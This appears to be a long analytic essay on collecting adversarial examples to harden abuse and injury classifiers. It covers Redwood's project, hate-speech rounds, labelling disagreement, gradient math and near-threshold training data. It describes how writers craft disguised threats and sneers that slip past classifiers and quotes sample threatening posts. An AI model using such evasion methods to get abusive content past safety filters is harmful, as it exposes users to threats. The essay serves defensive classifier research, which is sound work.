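Animosity, the implicit kind of abuse, fooled the classifier at least twice as often as threats did in every round where the team recorded both. Writers judged by their success rate would therefore do better writing animosity, and its share of the data did rise while threats became rare. Multiplying the success rate for threats by the number of threats in each round gives about 69 that the classifier missed in the second round, 26 in the third and 15 in the fourth, when the team collected more than 10,000 entries.

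The team's changes to the instructions also affected these numbers, and writers made about half the entries in the later rounds without live feedback. The writers also gained experience, so the classifier may have kept improving on threats even though the figure for them stayed at 18%.

### Twenty rounds instead of four

Wallace and colleagues ran the best controlled test of frequent retraining. Their workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote statements, some that followed from it and some that did not. Workers earned a bonus whenever a statement fooled the model and other people confirmed the label. Each of three groups wrote 550 statements per round.

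The retrained model became harder to fool, while the fixed one was about as easy to fool at the end as at the start. The statements written against the retrained model were the only ones whose grammar grew steadily more complex, and they resembled one another less than the statements in either of the other groups. We would expect this if writers repeat themselves against a fixed model and have to find new approaches when the model changes.

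The researchers trained models on each group's data and tested them on statements that they and other specialists had written without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. After that, adding more of it helped little, and the adversarial data gave better results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial data collected with the retrained target was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people, and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data.

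These results support dmz's suggestion that more frequent updates would have given Redwood more varied attacks. They don't show that the attacks would have been more severe, because nothing in the language task was harmful.

Theory also gives some support for a few rounds of retraining. According to *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), if ordinary training leaves an error rate of about ε, three rounds can reduce it to the order of ε². For an error rate of 5%, ε² is 0.25%, but the formula omits a constant that could make the real figure larger. The result also doesn't account for how serious each error is.

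### The case against frequent retraining

Frequent retraining takes money and staff time. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because people took longer to write and check it. They still considered it better value, since adding more ordinary data had stopped helping. A developer who can afford only a few hundred examples may not reach the point where ordinary data stops helping. Vidgen and colleagues also warn that quick rounds put pressure on the people who check the content between them.

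A classifier that keeps changing is also harder to evaluate. If writers succeed less often in the fifth round than in the fourth, the classifier may have improved, but the writers may also be tired or new to the task. Nie and colleagues note that the error rate is a fair measure only if the writers and the difficulty of the material stay constant.

Retraining does not always improve a classifier. In the English hate-speech project, the classifier retrained after the first round did slightly worse than the original on third-round entries and handled permitted sentences in HateCheck less well. If the team had deployed each new version immediately, users would have noticed more over-blocking.

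Examples may also be useful mainly for training the model that writers attacked. Wallace and colleagues checked this by training a different language model on each group's data. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the fixed target and 85.8% with data from the retrained one. The benefit carried over to the new model, but retraining's advantage over the fixed target was smaller than with the original type of model. On two outside test sets built from other texts, none of the three kinds of data made a clear difference.

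Nie and colleagues trained several models and picked one at random for each attempt, which made a quirk of any one model less useful to a writer. The examples from the second round also fooled models other than the ones they were written against. One such model, trained on the same earlier data, got only 19.3% of them right, below the 33% expected from guessing. Similarly, in GAHD, many examples translated from English fooled German classifiers. These translations made up 38% of the data set but 67% of the examples that both Google's and OpenAI's moderation services got wrong.

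These objections are reasons to retrain less often, but not to stop, because writers can keep exploiting the same weakness in a classifier that never changes.

### The cost to writers

Writers asked for more egregious examples have to spend their working day inventing threats or describing injuries. In the last two rounds, Vidgen and colleagues also sent their writers to hateful forums for ideas. More than half of the 20 writers had been targets of online abuse.

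The team paid writers £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage, and paid for training and meetings. Writers had a daily group meeting, at least one private session and a messaging channel to the specialists who ran the project. The team says it followed published guidance on protecting and monitoring wellbeing, but it reports no measurements of how the work affected the writers. The project ran from September 2020 to January 2021, so it doesn't show how people cope with today's larger operations.

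Schneider and Goldzycher cite 2023 research in which exposure to hate speech weakened people's ability to understand others' pain. That research concerns reading hate speech, and writing it may be easier or harder to bear. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that workers who assemble attack prompts must make difficult judgments without clear guidance or support. This is evidence of poor working conditions, but it doesn't show how often the work harms people's health.

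Given such limited evidence, a cautious developer would let writers refuse a severe assignment without losing pay, alternate severe tasks with mild ones, and ask about wellbeing throughout the project. But if writers can refuse to write death threats, those who accept may differ from the rest, so writers are no longer assigned to severity bands fully at random. Good supervision also limits the size of the team. Vidgen and colleagues kept theirs small partly to protect the writers, but this gave a few people's habits more influence on the data.

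### One budget, two schedules

If the forum can pay for 400 hours of work, it could run two rounds of 200 hours or eight rounds of 50. Each round would use 10 of its hours for retraining, checking the new classifier and briefing the writers.

A confirmed post takes 30 minutes against the first classifier. In the study by Nie and colleagues, the time per confirmed example rose by 78% between the first two rounds. The calculation below assumes the same rise after a large round and a rise of about 16% after each small one, which compounds to 78% after four small rounds. These assumptions probably overstate the effect of retraining, because Nie and colleagues also switched to a stronger type of model.

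Suppose also that one post in four uses a new disguise until the writers run out of ideas and only repeat old ones. The results then depend on how soon that happens.

| | Two large rounds | Eight small rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hours left for writing | 380 | 320 |
| Minutes per post in the last round | 54 | 83 |
| Confirmed posts in total | 593 | 407 |
| Confirmed posts in the last round | 213 | 29 |
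| New disguises if writers run out after 40 posts per round | 20 | 75 |
| New disguises if they never run out | 148 | 102 |

The large rounds always produce more posts, but the small rounds produce more new disguises if writers run out of ideas before they have written about 200 posts against one classifier. The forum can find out when this happens by having labellers mark each post as a new disguise or a repeat, and can retrain the classifier when new disguises become scarce.

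Neither schedule controls how severe the posts are. If writers soften their posts after each retraining, they can do so seven times over eight rounds but only once over two. The forum should therefore set aside a fixed number of hours in every round for writing threats of serious injury or death, even when it takes longer to write ones that fool the classifier.

The last small round would also contain only about ten posts in each of the three severity bands, too few to tell whether serious threats had become harder to get past the classifier. The forum could retrain often at first and save perhaps 100 hours for a longer final round against a fixed classifier.

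## Checking that the examples break the rule

At the end of a round, the forum has posts that its classifier passed, but only their writers have said that the posts break the rule. A writer who earns credit for each success gains by calling a doubtful post a violation, so someone else has to read the posts before the forum pays for them or trains its classifier on them.

### Honest writers need checking too

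Labellers confirmed fewer than half of Redwood's manual examples, which might suggest careless writers, but honest ones can produce a similar result.

Suppose the forum's writers produce 1,000 drafts meant to break the rule, and 900 of them do. If the classifier passes 10% of the violations and 90% of the harmless drafts, 90 of each get through, so only half of the drafts that pass are violations. If a retrained classifier passes 5% of the violations and still passes 90% of the harmless drafts, that share falls to a third. These figures are invented, but in general, selecting texts that a classifier rates as safe also selects the writers' mistakes, and the share of mistakes grows as the classifier catches more violations.

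Ziegler and colleagues give these shares for Redwood's data. The team kept the validation examples out of training and used them to choose between models.

| Share labelled as injuries | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual examples | 46% of 1,492 | 47% of 253 | none |
| Tool-assisted examples | 62% of 4,904 | 67% of 1,513 | 84% of 1,584 |

*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a Redwood Research retrospective by dmz, gives 79% instead of 62% for the tool-assisted training examples, possibly because the higher figure includes "Unsure" answers as well as "Yes" answers. If so, labellers were unsure about roughly one example in six.

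The 84% for the test examples is not directly comparable with the training figures, because labellers of the test data could not answer "Unsure". Some of the rise from 62% may come from borderline passages that they had to label as either breaking the rule or not.

### How Redwood's labellers worked

More than 100 people labelled passages for Redwood, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Redwood found the labellers through the freelance site Upwork, Surge AI and a Facebook post, and its own staff also labelled some passages. Labellers had to match the staff's answers on ten passages to show they understood the task, and Redwood audited a sample of their work. Surge AI says it trained its team on Redwood's precise instructions.

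Redwood didn't tell labellers where a passage came from. This was sensible, because a labeller who knows that the writer thought a passage described an injury may keep looking until they find one.

Most of the training passages (89%) had only one labeller. When labellers disagreed, a staff member's label took priority. If there was no staff label, the most common answer was used, and ties went to the more serious answer ("Yes", then "Unsure", then "No").

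The team was more careful with the test data. Two people labelled each passage, and a more trusted auditor settled their disagreements. The labellers disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 ordinary passages (0.39%) and on 351 of the adversarial ones (10.2%, according to Ziegler and colleagues).

The disagreement rate for adversarial passages is hard to check. If 351 disagreements are 10.2% of the total, there were about 3,440 passages, but the paper lists only 1,584 adversarial test examples. If all 351 came from those examples, the rate would be 22%.

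The two rates also exaggerate how much harder adversarial injuries are to judge. Almost all ordinary passages plainly contain no injury, so labellers rarely disagree about them. The ordinary test data had 16 disagreements for every 100 injuries. If 84% of the adversarial passages contained injuries, the figure for the adversarial data is about 12 if there were 3,440 passages, or 26 if there were 1,584.

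### Mistakes or ambiguity

A disagreement rate can be turned into an estimate of how often labellers make mistakes. Suppose that every passage has a right answer, and that each labeller gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the other. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate d is

d = 2e(1 − e)

and the smaller solution for e is

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

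The labellers' disagreement rate, d, is 0.0039 for ordinary passages and 0.102 for adversarial ones, which puts each labeller's error rate, e, at about 0.2% and 5.4% respectively. Both labellers would be wrong about only 0.3% of adversarial passages, so sending disagreements to an auditor would catch nearly every mistake.

This doesn't work when a passage has no right answer. Redwood's final classifier missed the passage about someone who had not looked well. The researchers thought he was probably hurt or ill, but noted that he could have been drunk. Two careful people can disagree about this without either making a mistake.

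The same 10.2% would appear if labellers were as reliable on adversarial passages as on ordinary ones, but one adversarial passage in five was a toss-up:

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.0039 ≈ 0.10

On this account, the auditor sees only half of the ambiguous passages. The two labellers happen to agree on the other half, which make up 10% of all the adversarial passages, so those enter the data with nothing to mark them as ambiguous.

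A developer can test which account is closer to the truth by having five labellers judge each text in a sample. If the labellers make independent mistakes 5.4% of the time, they will split three to two on about 3% of the texts. If they are instead equally likely to choose either label on one text in five, they will split that way on about 12%. More training for labellers can reduce mistakes, but fixing ambiguous texts requires a clearer rule or different instructions to the writers.

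The estimate also fails if labellers tend to make the same mistake. For example, if none of them recognises an unfamiliar insult, they will all agree on the wrong label.

### What to do with doubtful examples

The way the forum settles doubt about labels determines whether borderline examples are dropped from the data or kept as violations. Suppose 40% of labellers call the post "What a brave choice of topic" an insult, 40% call it permitted and 20% are unsure. Suppose also that 96% say the courteous threat to break someone's legs is against the rule, 2% say it isn't and 2% are unsure, and that unsure labellers split evenly when they have to choose. The table gives the rounded results, assuming labellers judge independently. A threat counts as lost if the forum discards it or marks it as permitted.

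| Method | Sneer becomes a violation | Sneer becomes permitted | Forum discards the sneer | Threat lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller, "unsure" counts as a violation | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2% |
| Two labellers, the more serious answer wins | 84% | 16% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| One labeller, forced to say yes or no | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3% |
| Majority of three, forced to say yes or no | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.3% |
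| Three must all say yes or all say no | 6% | 6% | 87% | 12% |

Counting "unsure" as a violation, as Redwood did in training, adds borderline texts to the set of violations. Using the more serious label when two labels disagree adds even more. Redwood also did this in its training data, so a second label could make a borderline passage more likely to count as an injury.

A forced choice hides the doubt, which is how many borderline passages came to count as successful attacks in Redwood's tests.

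A majority vote corrects occasional mistakes on clear texts, but it doesn't remove borderline ones, because three people voting yes or no always produce a majority, even on a text that divides readers evenly. If 55% of readers would call a remark an insult, a large enough panel will nearly always label it one, and the label won't show how close the vote was.

Requiring unanimity is the only method in the table that removes most of the borderline posts. It also discards 12% of the forum's courteous threats, and in practice the losses won't be random. A threat that depends on local slang or unusually polite phrasing is more likely than a plain one to confuse one reader in three, and it may be just the kind of example the classifier needs.

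An expert can keep some of these threats from being discarded. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) had three people judge toxic comments that software had edited to get past classifiers. If the three disagreed on a label, a fourth person decided. The researchers also removed everything marked "unsure" from the examples used to train their own checking models.

Having an expert decide works well when the rule settles a question but some labellers don't know the answer, such as whether an injury to a vampire counts. When the rule doesn't settle it, an expert who must say yes or no is guessing, and the guess looks authoritative. The forum should let its expert mark posts as ambiguous, and set those posts aside.

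Soft labels preserve labellers' uncertainty. The developer labels each post with the share of labellers who said it breaks the rule, instead of 1 for a violation or 0 for permitted. If each "unsure" counts as half a vote, the sneer gets 0.50 and the courteous threat gets 0.97. Training then pushes the classifier's scores towards those numbers.

A soft label keeps a borderline post in the training data without marking it as a full violation, but its effect depends on the threshold. The forum blocks anything above 0.50, so a post with a target of 0.50 is right at the cut-off. At Redwood's threshold of about 0.002, a classifier that learned the same target would score the post far above the threshold and block it. A developer with a very low threshold therefore can't rely on soft labels to keep borderline texts from being blocked.

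### Filtering a large collection

Human checking becomes expensive when software produces the examples. Zhu and colleagues ran 25 automatic methods that change words or characters in toxic comments until a classifier no longer flags them. The methods produced 936,742 examples, many of them useless. One replaced "incompetent idiots" with "capable geeks", and the classifier didn't flag it only because the insult was gone.

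They filtered the examples in stages and had people judge a random sample of 200 at each one.

| After this stage | Examples left | Share that people judged toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% |
| Poor grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.7% |
| Unnatural text removed | 401,782 | 88.0% |
| Apparently harmless text removed | 264,672 | 94.2% |

Only the last stage checked whether the text was still toxic. It kept an example only if two models both classified it as toxic. The first, a general language model given five worked examples, was 76% accurate. The second, a smaller model trained on the human labels, had an F1 of 94.

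With samples of 200, the real improvement in quality from the raw set to the final set could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points. Based on the sampled shares, the last stage removed about 33,000 harmless texts but also about 104,000 toxic ones, or about three good examples for every bad one.

The toxic texts this filter removed probably include some of the best attacks, because an example that fools both the target classifier and the checking models is especially useful for training. A developer could instead accept a text, subject to spot checks, when two models both classify it as toxic, and send it to a labeller when they disagree.

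Safe near misses also need checking, to confirm that they don't break the rule. Zhu and colleagues also edited harmless comments until a classifier flagged them. Of the 40,386 that reached the last stage, only 4,193 were judged harmless. Many of the edits had probably made harmless comments rude, so the classifier was right to flag them.

In one comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained some classifiers on filtered examples and others on the same number of unfiltered ones. The miss rates were close, at 14.6% with filtering and 16.6% without for one type of model, and 23.3% with and 22.9% without for another. Filtering matters more when the examples are used to test a classifier, because a harmless text wrongly marked as toxic counts as a miss when the classifier correctly passes it.

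Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that such checking can be informal elsewhere. They interviewed 22 people who mostly test chatbots, and so judge a chatbot's replies as well as the requests. Eight reported that people did some of the checking. Most described no criteria for choosing those people, and one worried that anonymous workers would rush to earn more. Another used a program first, then fixed rules, then "human eyes".

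Some of the disputes were about the rule. One participant deleted 100 copyright prompts from a well-known test set because he disagreed with their labels. Another, working abroad, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from his home country's. Others were unsure whether to count bomb-making instructions that wouldn't work. The forum could face the same problem with a threat that nobody could carry out, so it should settle the point in its rule before labelling starts.

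Several participants used language models as judges because they had too much material for people to read. One had collected more than two million conversations. Another found that a model gave different scores when it judged the same prompt more than once. A third recommended testing any judge model on a small set before relying on it. For adversarial examples, that set should include texts that have already fooled a classifier, since a judge that does well on ordinary text may fail on these.

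### Rating severity and certainty separately

A text can pass all these checks and still be trivial. Zhu and colleagues' illustration of a good adversarial example replaces "imbecile" with "knucklehead". The result is still an insult, so the label is right, but it is not egregious. To find out how many of its examples are egregious, a developer also needs to ask how severe each one is.

Redwood's egregiousness ratings combined severity with likelihood, so a middling score could mean either a bruise that definitely happened or a death that might have. In the invented ratings below, ten labellers judge whether each post breaks the rule, then rate from 0 to 10 how bad it would be if it did. The last column multiplies the severity by the share of labellers who said yes, which is one simple way to combine the two.

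| Post | Labellers who say it breaks the rule | Severity if it does | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What a brave choice of topic." | 4 of 10 | 2 | 0.8 |
| "You're an idiot." | 10 of 10 | 3 | 3.0 |
| "People who post like that should watch their step." | 4 of 10 | 8 | 3.2 |
| "Kindly stay in this evening, as I shall be calling to break your legs." | 10 of 10 | 8 | 8.0 |

The plain insult and the vague warning get almost the same combined score, but the forum should treat them differently. The insult is clearly a mild violation, while the warning is either a serious threat or friendly advice, and labellers can't tell which. With separate ratings, the forum can keep the insult in its lowest severity band and set the warning aside.

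To keep the two measures separate, the severity question can ask how bad a post would be if the writer meant it as a threat. If it just asks how bad the post is, some labellers will give the vague warning a low rating because they doubt that it is a threat.

Severity ratings also need a check on agreement. Only one researcher rated Redwood's forty examples, so there is no way to know whether a colleague would have given similar numbers. With two raters, the simplest measure is how often they choose the same number, but this treats a near miss like a complete disagreement. Weighted kappa, a standard measure, takes the size of the gap into account:

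κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two ratings) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The expected gap comes from pairing the two raters' scores at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people rate ten posts from 1 to 4. One gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 1 and the other gives 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 1. They match on six posts and are one point apart on the other four. The average squared gap between their ratings is 0.4, and pairing the ratings at random would give 2.7. κ is one minus the ratio of these two numbers, or 0.85. If they had been two points apart on the four posts where they disagree, with a similar spread of ratings, they would still match 60% of the time, but κ would be about 0.41.

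If most posts are mild insults and both raters recognise them as such, κ can be high even when the raters disagree about which threats are serious. The forum should therefore check agreement separately for posts near the lower limit of its most serious band, where wrong ratings most distort its count of egregious examples.

The forum could have two people label every post and bring in three more whenever the writer says it belongs in the most serious severity band, even if the first two agree. A post would enter that band only if at least four of the five said it broke the rule and the median severity rating reached the band's lower limit. At two minutes per labeller, five labellers would take ten minutes in total to check a threat that took half an hour to write.

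## How borderline and egregious examples move the learned boundary

When the forum trains a classifier on its checked posts, we can calculate how much each post changes the classifier. The calculation is short for a simple classifier, and most of it also applies to large language models. It uses the post's current score, its label and the features it shares with other posts, but not its severity.

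### The pull of a single example

A logistic classifier, one of the simplest kinds, describes each text by a list of numbers called features, such as how often a certain word occurs. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total z into a score p between 0 and 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the labels. If y is 1 for a violation and 0 for permitted text, the logistic loss on one text is

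loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Differentiating this with respect to p gives −y/p + (1 − y)/(1 − p). The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), and multiplying the two leaves p − y. Since z rises by x when w rises by 1, the gradient for each weight is

gradient = (p − y) × x

Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. A violation has y = 1, so the weights on its features rise in proportion to 1 − p, which we can call the example's pull.

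| Violation's score before the step | Pull |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

A plain death threat that the classifier already scores at 0.99 has about a hundredth of the pull on the boundary that a violation scored at 0.001 has, so the forum would gain little by collecting more threats of a kind it already catches, however severe. Violations that the classifier confidently misses have the most pull, but a sneer scored at 0.02 has exactly as much as a courteous threat with the same score.

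The same is true of Redwood's data. In the recorded attack, the writer's passage had a final score of 0.0034, which gives it a pull of 0.997. Nate Thomas's example, an unmistakable death, scored 0.0010, which gives it a pull of 0.999. If egregious examples would have helped Redwood more, it must be because they had more reliable labels or different features.

Even a large pull can raise the score only slightly. The total z is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), which is −6.9 at a score of 0.001, −6.2 at 0.002 and 0 at 0.5. Training has to raise z by only 0.7 to move a violation scored 0.001 past a threshold of 0.002, but by 6.9 to move it past 0.5. This fits dmz's finding that Redwood's classifier scored almost none of the held-out attacks above 50%, although it caught most of the injuries at its much lower threshold.

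In a neural network, the earlier layers compute the features, so training changes the features too. But if the network ends in a logistic score and trains on this loss, its last layer still has the same gradient, and the factor p − y also multiplies the changes to every earlier layer.

### What wrong labels cost

Suppose that labellers mark a share q of the violations at some score as permitted. Each correctly labelled violation pushes the weights up by 1 − p, and each mislabelled one pushes them down by p. The average pull is

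(1 − q)(1 − p) − qp = 1 − p − q

At a score of 0.5, this equals 0.5 − q, or 0.5 × (1 − 2q), so the errors reduce the average pull to (1 − 2q) times its full size.

| Share mislabelled | Average pull at a score of 0.5 | Average pull at a score of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.48 |

With 20% of the labels wrong, the forum needs about 1.7 times as many near-threshold posts to get the same total pull, and with 40% wrong it needs five times as many. Confident misses lose a smaller proportion of their pull at first. As their scores rise, though, the average pull shrinks, and it reaches zero when p equals 1 − q. If labellers split evenly over a certain kind of sneer, training will move such sneers towards 0.50 and then stop, and more examples of the same kind won't take them any higher. (This assumes that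 the classifier can't tell the mislabelled posts from the others. A large model may memorise some of the individual labels.)

The opposite mistake, labelling a harmless post as a violation, is worse. If the post scores 0.001, it pulls on the boundary with a weight of 0.999, as hard as a real violation that the classifier confidently missed. Writers' mistakes are also concentrated in low-scoring submissions, so the forum should check labels most carefully on the examples that will move its classifier furthest.

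### When borderline examples would be enough

Borderline data would be enough if the classifier always gave higher scores to violations that people judge more severe. Training that lifted mild insults above the threshold would then lift every threat above it too, because threats are more severe. The forum could train on mild insults alone and never ask anyone to write threats.

The assumption is plausible on average, since threats got past the classifier in the English hate-speech project less than half as often as implicit abuse did. But the argument works only if the assumption holds for every text, including texts people wrote to violate it. The courteous threat scores 0.02, well below many rude but trivial posts, and Redwood's classifier passed a text containing an explicit death. The assumption must also hold after the classifier is trained, since training can change the order of the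 scores.

A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose the forum's classifier has only two features, one for mock praise and one for an injury announced as a courtesy. A sneer has only the first feature, and a courteous threat has only the second. Both weights start at zero and the constant stays at −4, so every post starts with a score of about 0.02. The forum then trains on sneers correctly labelled as violations, and each step adds the full pull to the weight.

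| Training steps on sneers | Weight on mock praise | Score of a sneer | Weight on courteous injury | Score of a courteous threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.19 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 5.67 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.02 |

After five steps the classifier blocks sneers at the forum's threshold of 0.50, but the threat's score hasn't changed. The courteous-injury feature is 0 in every sneer, so its gradient is (p − 1) × 0, and its weight wouldn't change even after ten thousand sneers. Letting training raise the constant would raise the threat's score, but also the score of every ordinary post.

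Training has also put the scores in reverse order of severity. The sneer and the threat began with equal scores, but the trivial sneer now scores 0.84 and the serious threat 0.02.

If the forum instead trained its classifier only on courteous threats, the weight on mock praise would not change and the classifier would still miss the sneers. The example therefore supports covering each kind of failure, and it supports collecting egregious data only where severe failures have features that milder ones lack.

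Real texts usually share some features. One training step on a text with features x changes the total z of another text, with features x′, by

step size × pull × (x₁x′₁ + x₂x′₂ + ...)

The sum in brackets measures how much the two texts overlap. If the courteous threat also contained mock praise at half strength, ten steps on sneers would raise its score to 0.24, which is still below the forum's threshold but far above its starting score. A large language model probably uses many of the same features to represent mockery and menace, so the overlap is unlikely to be exactly zero. The example proves that training on borderline posts can fail completely, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

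### Which examples are the most useful?

The two-feature example supports part of dmz's case for training on the most egregious failures, since it shows that these failures can remain after training on milder ones, even if everything else goes well. It doesn't show that this happened at Redwood, where the classifier's small size may also have contributed.

An older line of research favours hard examples, meaning those that a model finds difficult, whatever people think of them. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, tracked how a language model's predictions changed as it made repeated passes over its training data. For each example they calculated two numbers:

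- confidence, the average probability that the model gave to the correct label
- variability, the standard deviation of that probability from one pass to the next.

They called examples with high variability "ambiguous" and those with low confidence and low variability "hard to learn". Then they trained new models on a third of the data at a time. In one data set, WinoGrande, the task is to choose which of two words fills a gap in a sentence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WinoGrande and on a separate test called WSC.

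| Training data | WinoGrande | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| A random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| The third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| The hardest third to learn | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| The most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on only the ambiguous third of the data gave better results on the separate test than training on the full data set. Three other data sets showed a similar pattern, with gains of about two points on tests from outside the training data.

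"Ambiguous" here describes the model's behaviour, which limits what this result shows about borderline data. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their two measures with human disagreement and found that people tended to disagree about examples with low confidence. Once confidence was taken into account, variability added little information about whether people would agree. The results therefore support training on texts for which the model's predictions fluctuate, but provide much less evidence about texts that divide readers.

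Many of the examples that were hard to learn were also mislabelled. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple detector to find mislabelled examples from the model's low confidence in their assigned labels, then checked 50 examples that it had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous to people, compared with 13% of the others. In a second data set, the figures were 76% and 4%. A developer who trains on confident misses is choosing similar examples, so they will need to check labels even more than a developer who picks examples at random.

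Easy examples were also necessary. A model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande did no better than guessing. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones was enough to make training work.

The gradient may explain this. An example has a small pull only once the model has learned to classify it, and a model at the start of training may have learned nothing. The forum's plain threats have a pull of 0.01 on the current classifier, but one trained from scratch would need them.

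### Hard examples and the amount of data

Whether hard examples help also depends on the amount of data. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied data pruning, which means discarding part of a training set before training. In their mathematical model, one simple classifier (the teacher) labels random inputs, and another (the student) learns from them. An example is hard if it lies close to the boundary between the two labels.

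They found that it is best to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it is scarce. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary is, and hard ones determine its exact position. A student model with few examples can overfit the hard ones before it has learned the rough position. The team saw the same switch when they trained an image classifier on real photographs.

Sorscher and colleagues also describe an earlier measure of difficulty, the EL2N score, that is close to the pull. To compute it, researchers briefly train about ten networks and average the size of their errors on an example. With two classes, the size of the error is proportional to the gap between p and y. Researchers could discard half of one standard image dataset without losing accuracy by keeping the examples with the largest average errors.

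*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, for a linear model with N features and a much larger number of examples, P, the best policy is to keep only the 2N hardest examples. With 40 features and 4,000 examples, the developer would keep 80 and discard the other 98%. As P grows, the test error then falls in proportion to N/P, whereas training on everything with a squared-error loss reduces it only in proportion to the square root of N/P. Here, those values are 1% and 10%, though the actual errors also depend on constants that the proportions leave out. Logistic loss already gives easy examples little influence, so pruning may improve it less.

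This result is consistent with the two-feature example because it rests on different assumptions. Dohmatob draws the training and test inputs from the same distribution, so every feature in the test also varies in the training data. The labels in his classification model follow a fixed boundary exactly, so no example is borderline in the human sense. The developer must also know roughly where the boundary lies to pick out the hardest examples. If no writer has submitted anything like the courteous threat, the assumption that training and test inputs share a distribution fails.

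*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) defines "keep hard" as keeping examples within a set distance of the boundary, which corresponds to near-threshold texts. This sense of "hard" is narrower than an attacker's because it excludes a violation scored at 0.001, which is far from the boundary on the wrong side. The paper also studies a rule that drops any example whose label disagrees with a trusted judge's, which would remove many borderline texts from the training data.

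So the case for hard examples is compatible with dmz's case for egregious ones. If the training data already includes every kind of violation, examples near the boundary are the best way to place it precisely. But if the data has no disguised threats, refining the boundary between sneers and friendly remarks won't help the classifier catch them. A forum with many examples of insults but only a handful of disguised threats might therefore look for hard insults, but start with threats whose disguises follow a clear pattern.

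### AIMS: training on near-threshold prompts

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained safety classifiers on near-threshold text. They started from a public collection of harmful and harmless requests to chatbots, trained three classifiers on a tenth of it, and averaged the classifiers' scores for the rest. Six students then annotated prompts with average scores between 0.35 and 0.65. For each prompt, a student wrote one sentence on what the user was trying to obtain (the intent) and chose one of four labels, from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful". The data set, AIMS, has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

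People often found these prompts clear. When two or more students annotated the same prompt, both members of a pair chose "Completely Harmful" in 23.9% of comparisons and "Completely Safe" in 15.6%. After the team merged the four labels into two, agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55. The band of scores therefore included both prompts that are hard for people and prompts that are hard only for classifiers.

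The labels measure certainty and contain little information about severity. One of the printed examples, a request for an insult about somebody's hairy back, is labeled "Completely Harmful". A classifier trained on such labels has no way to distinguish that request from one that could get somebody killed.

Ferrao and colleagues trained models on AIMS in several ways and tested them on five other collections of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, averaged an F1 of 74.9 before training and 79.2 after training on the intents and labels. The best version reached 83.6 with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model, scored 81.5 without extra training, and the best specialised safety classifier in the comparison scored 80.9.

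The comparisons below show where the gains came from. The first two rows use validation sets, so their figures can't be compared with the rest.

| Change | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Train Llama on labels alone | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| Train Llama on intents and labels | 67.0 | 75.0 |
| Replace the collection's original labels with the students' labels | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| Add the students' intents to their labels | 81.1 | 82.2 |
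| Reward accurate intents as well as correct labels | 81.8 | 83.6 |

Training the model to state the user's intent helped more than training it on labels alone. This makes sense for disguised requests, because the model has to describe what the user really wants. On the AIMS validation data, 64% of the errors that remained after simple training were harmful prompts that the model classified as safe, often because the intent it wrote repeated the prompt's cover story.

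The relabelling result is a rough check on the (1 − 2q) formula. The students disagreed with the original labels on 27.5% of prompts. If the original label was wrong in each of those cases, the average pull of the prompts at a score of 0.5 was 45% of its full size. Correcting the labels raised F1 by only 1.1 points. The gain may have been small because the students' labels also contain errors and the trained model had already learned a good deal about harmful requests. Three other models chose the prompts, so many of the prompts may not have scored near 0.5 on the trained model.

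None of these comparisons varies the range of classifier scores used to select prompts. To credit the gains to near-threshold prompts, the team would also have had to train the same models on 1,275 annotated random prompts and on 1,275 annotated prompts that the classifiers got confidently wrong. AIMS shows that training on a small set of near-threshold prompts, with careful labels and written intents, can produce a competitive classifier. An average F1 score counts a missed insult and a missed bomb threat equally, so it doesn't show whether that classifier would still let the worst requests through.

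### What a pair of near-identical texts teaches

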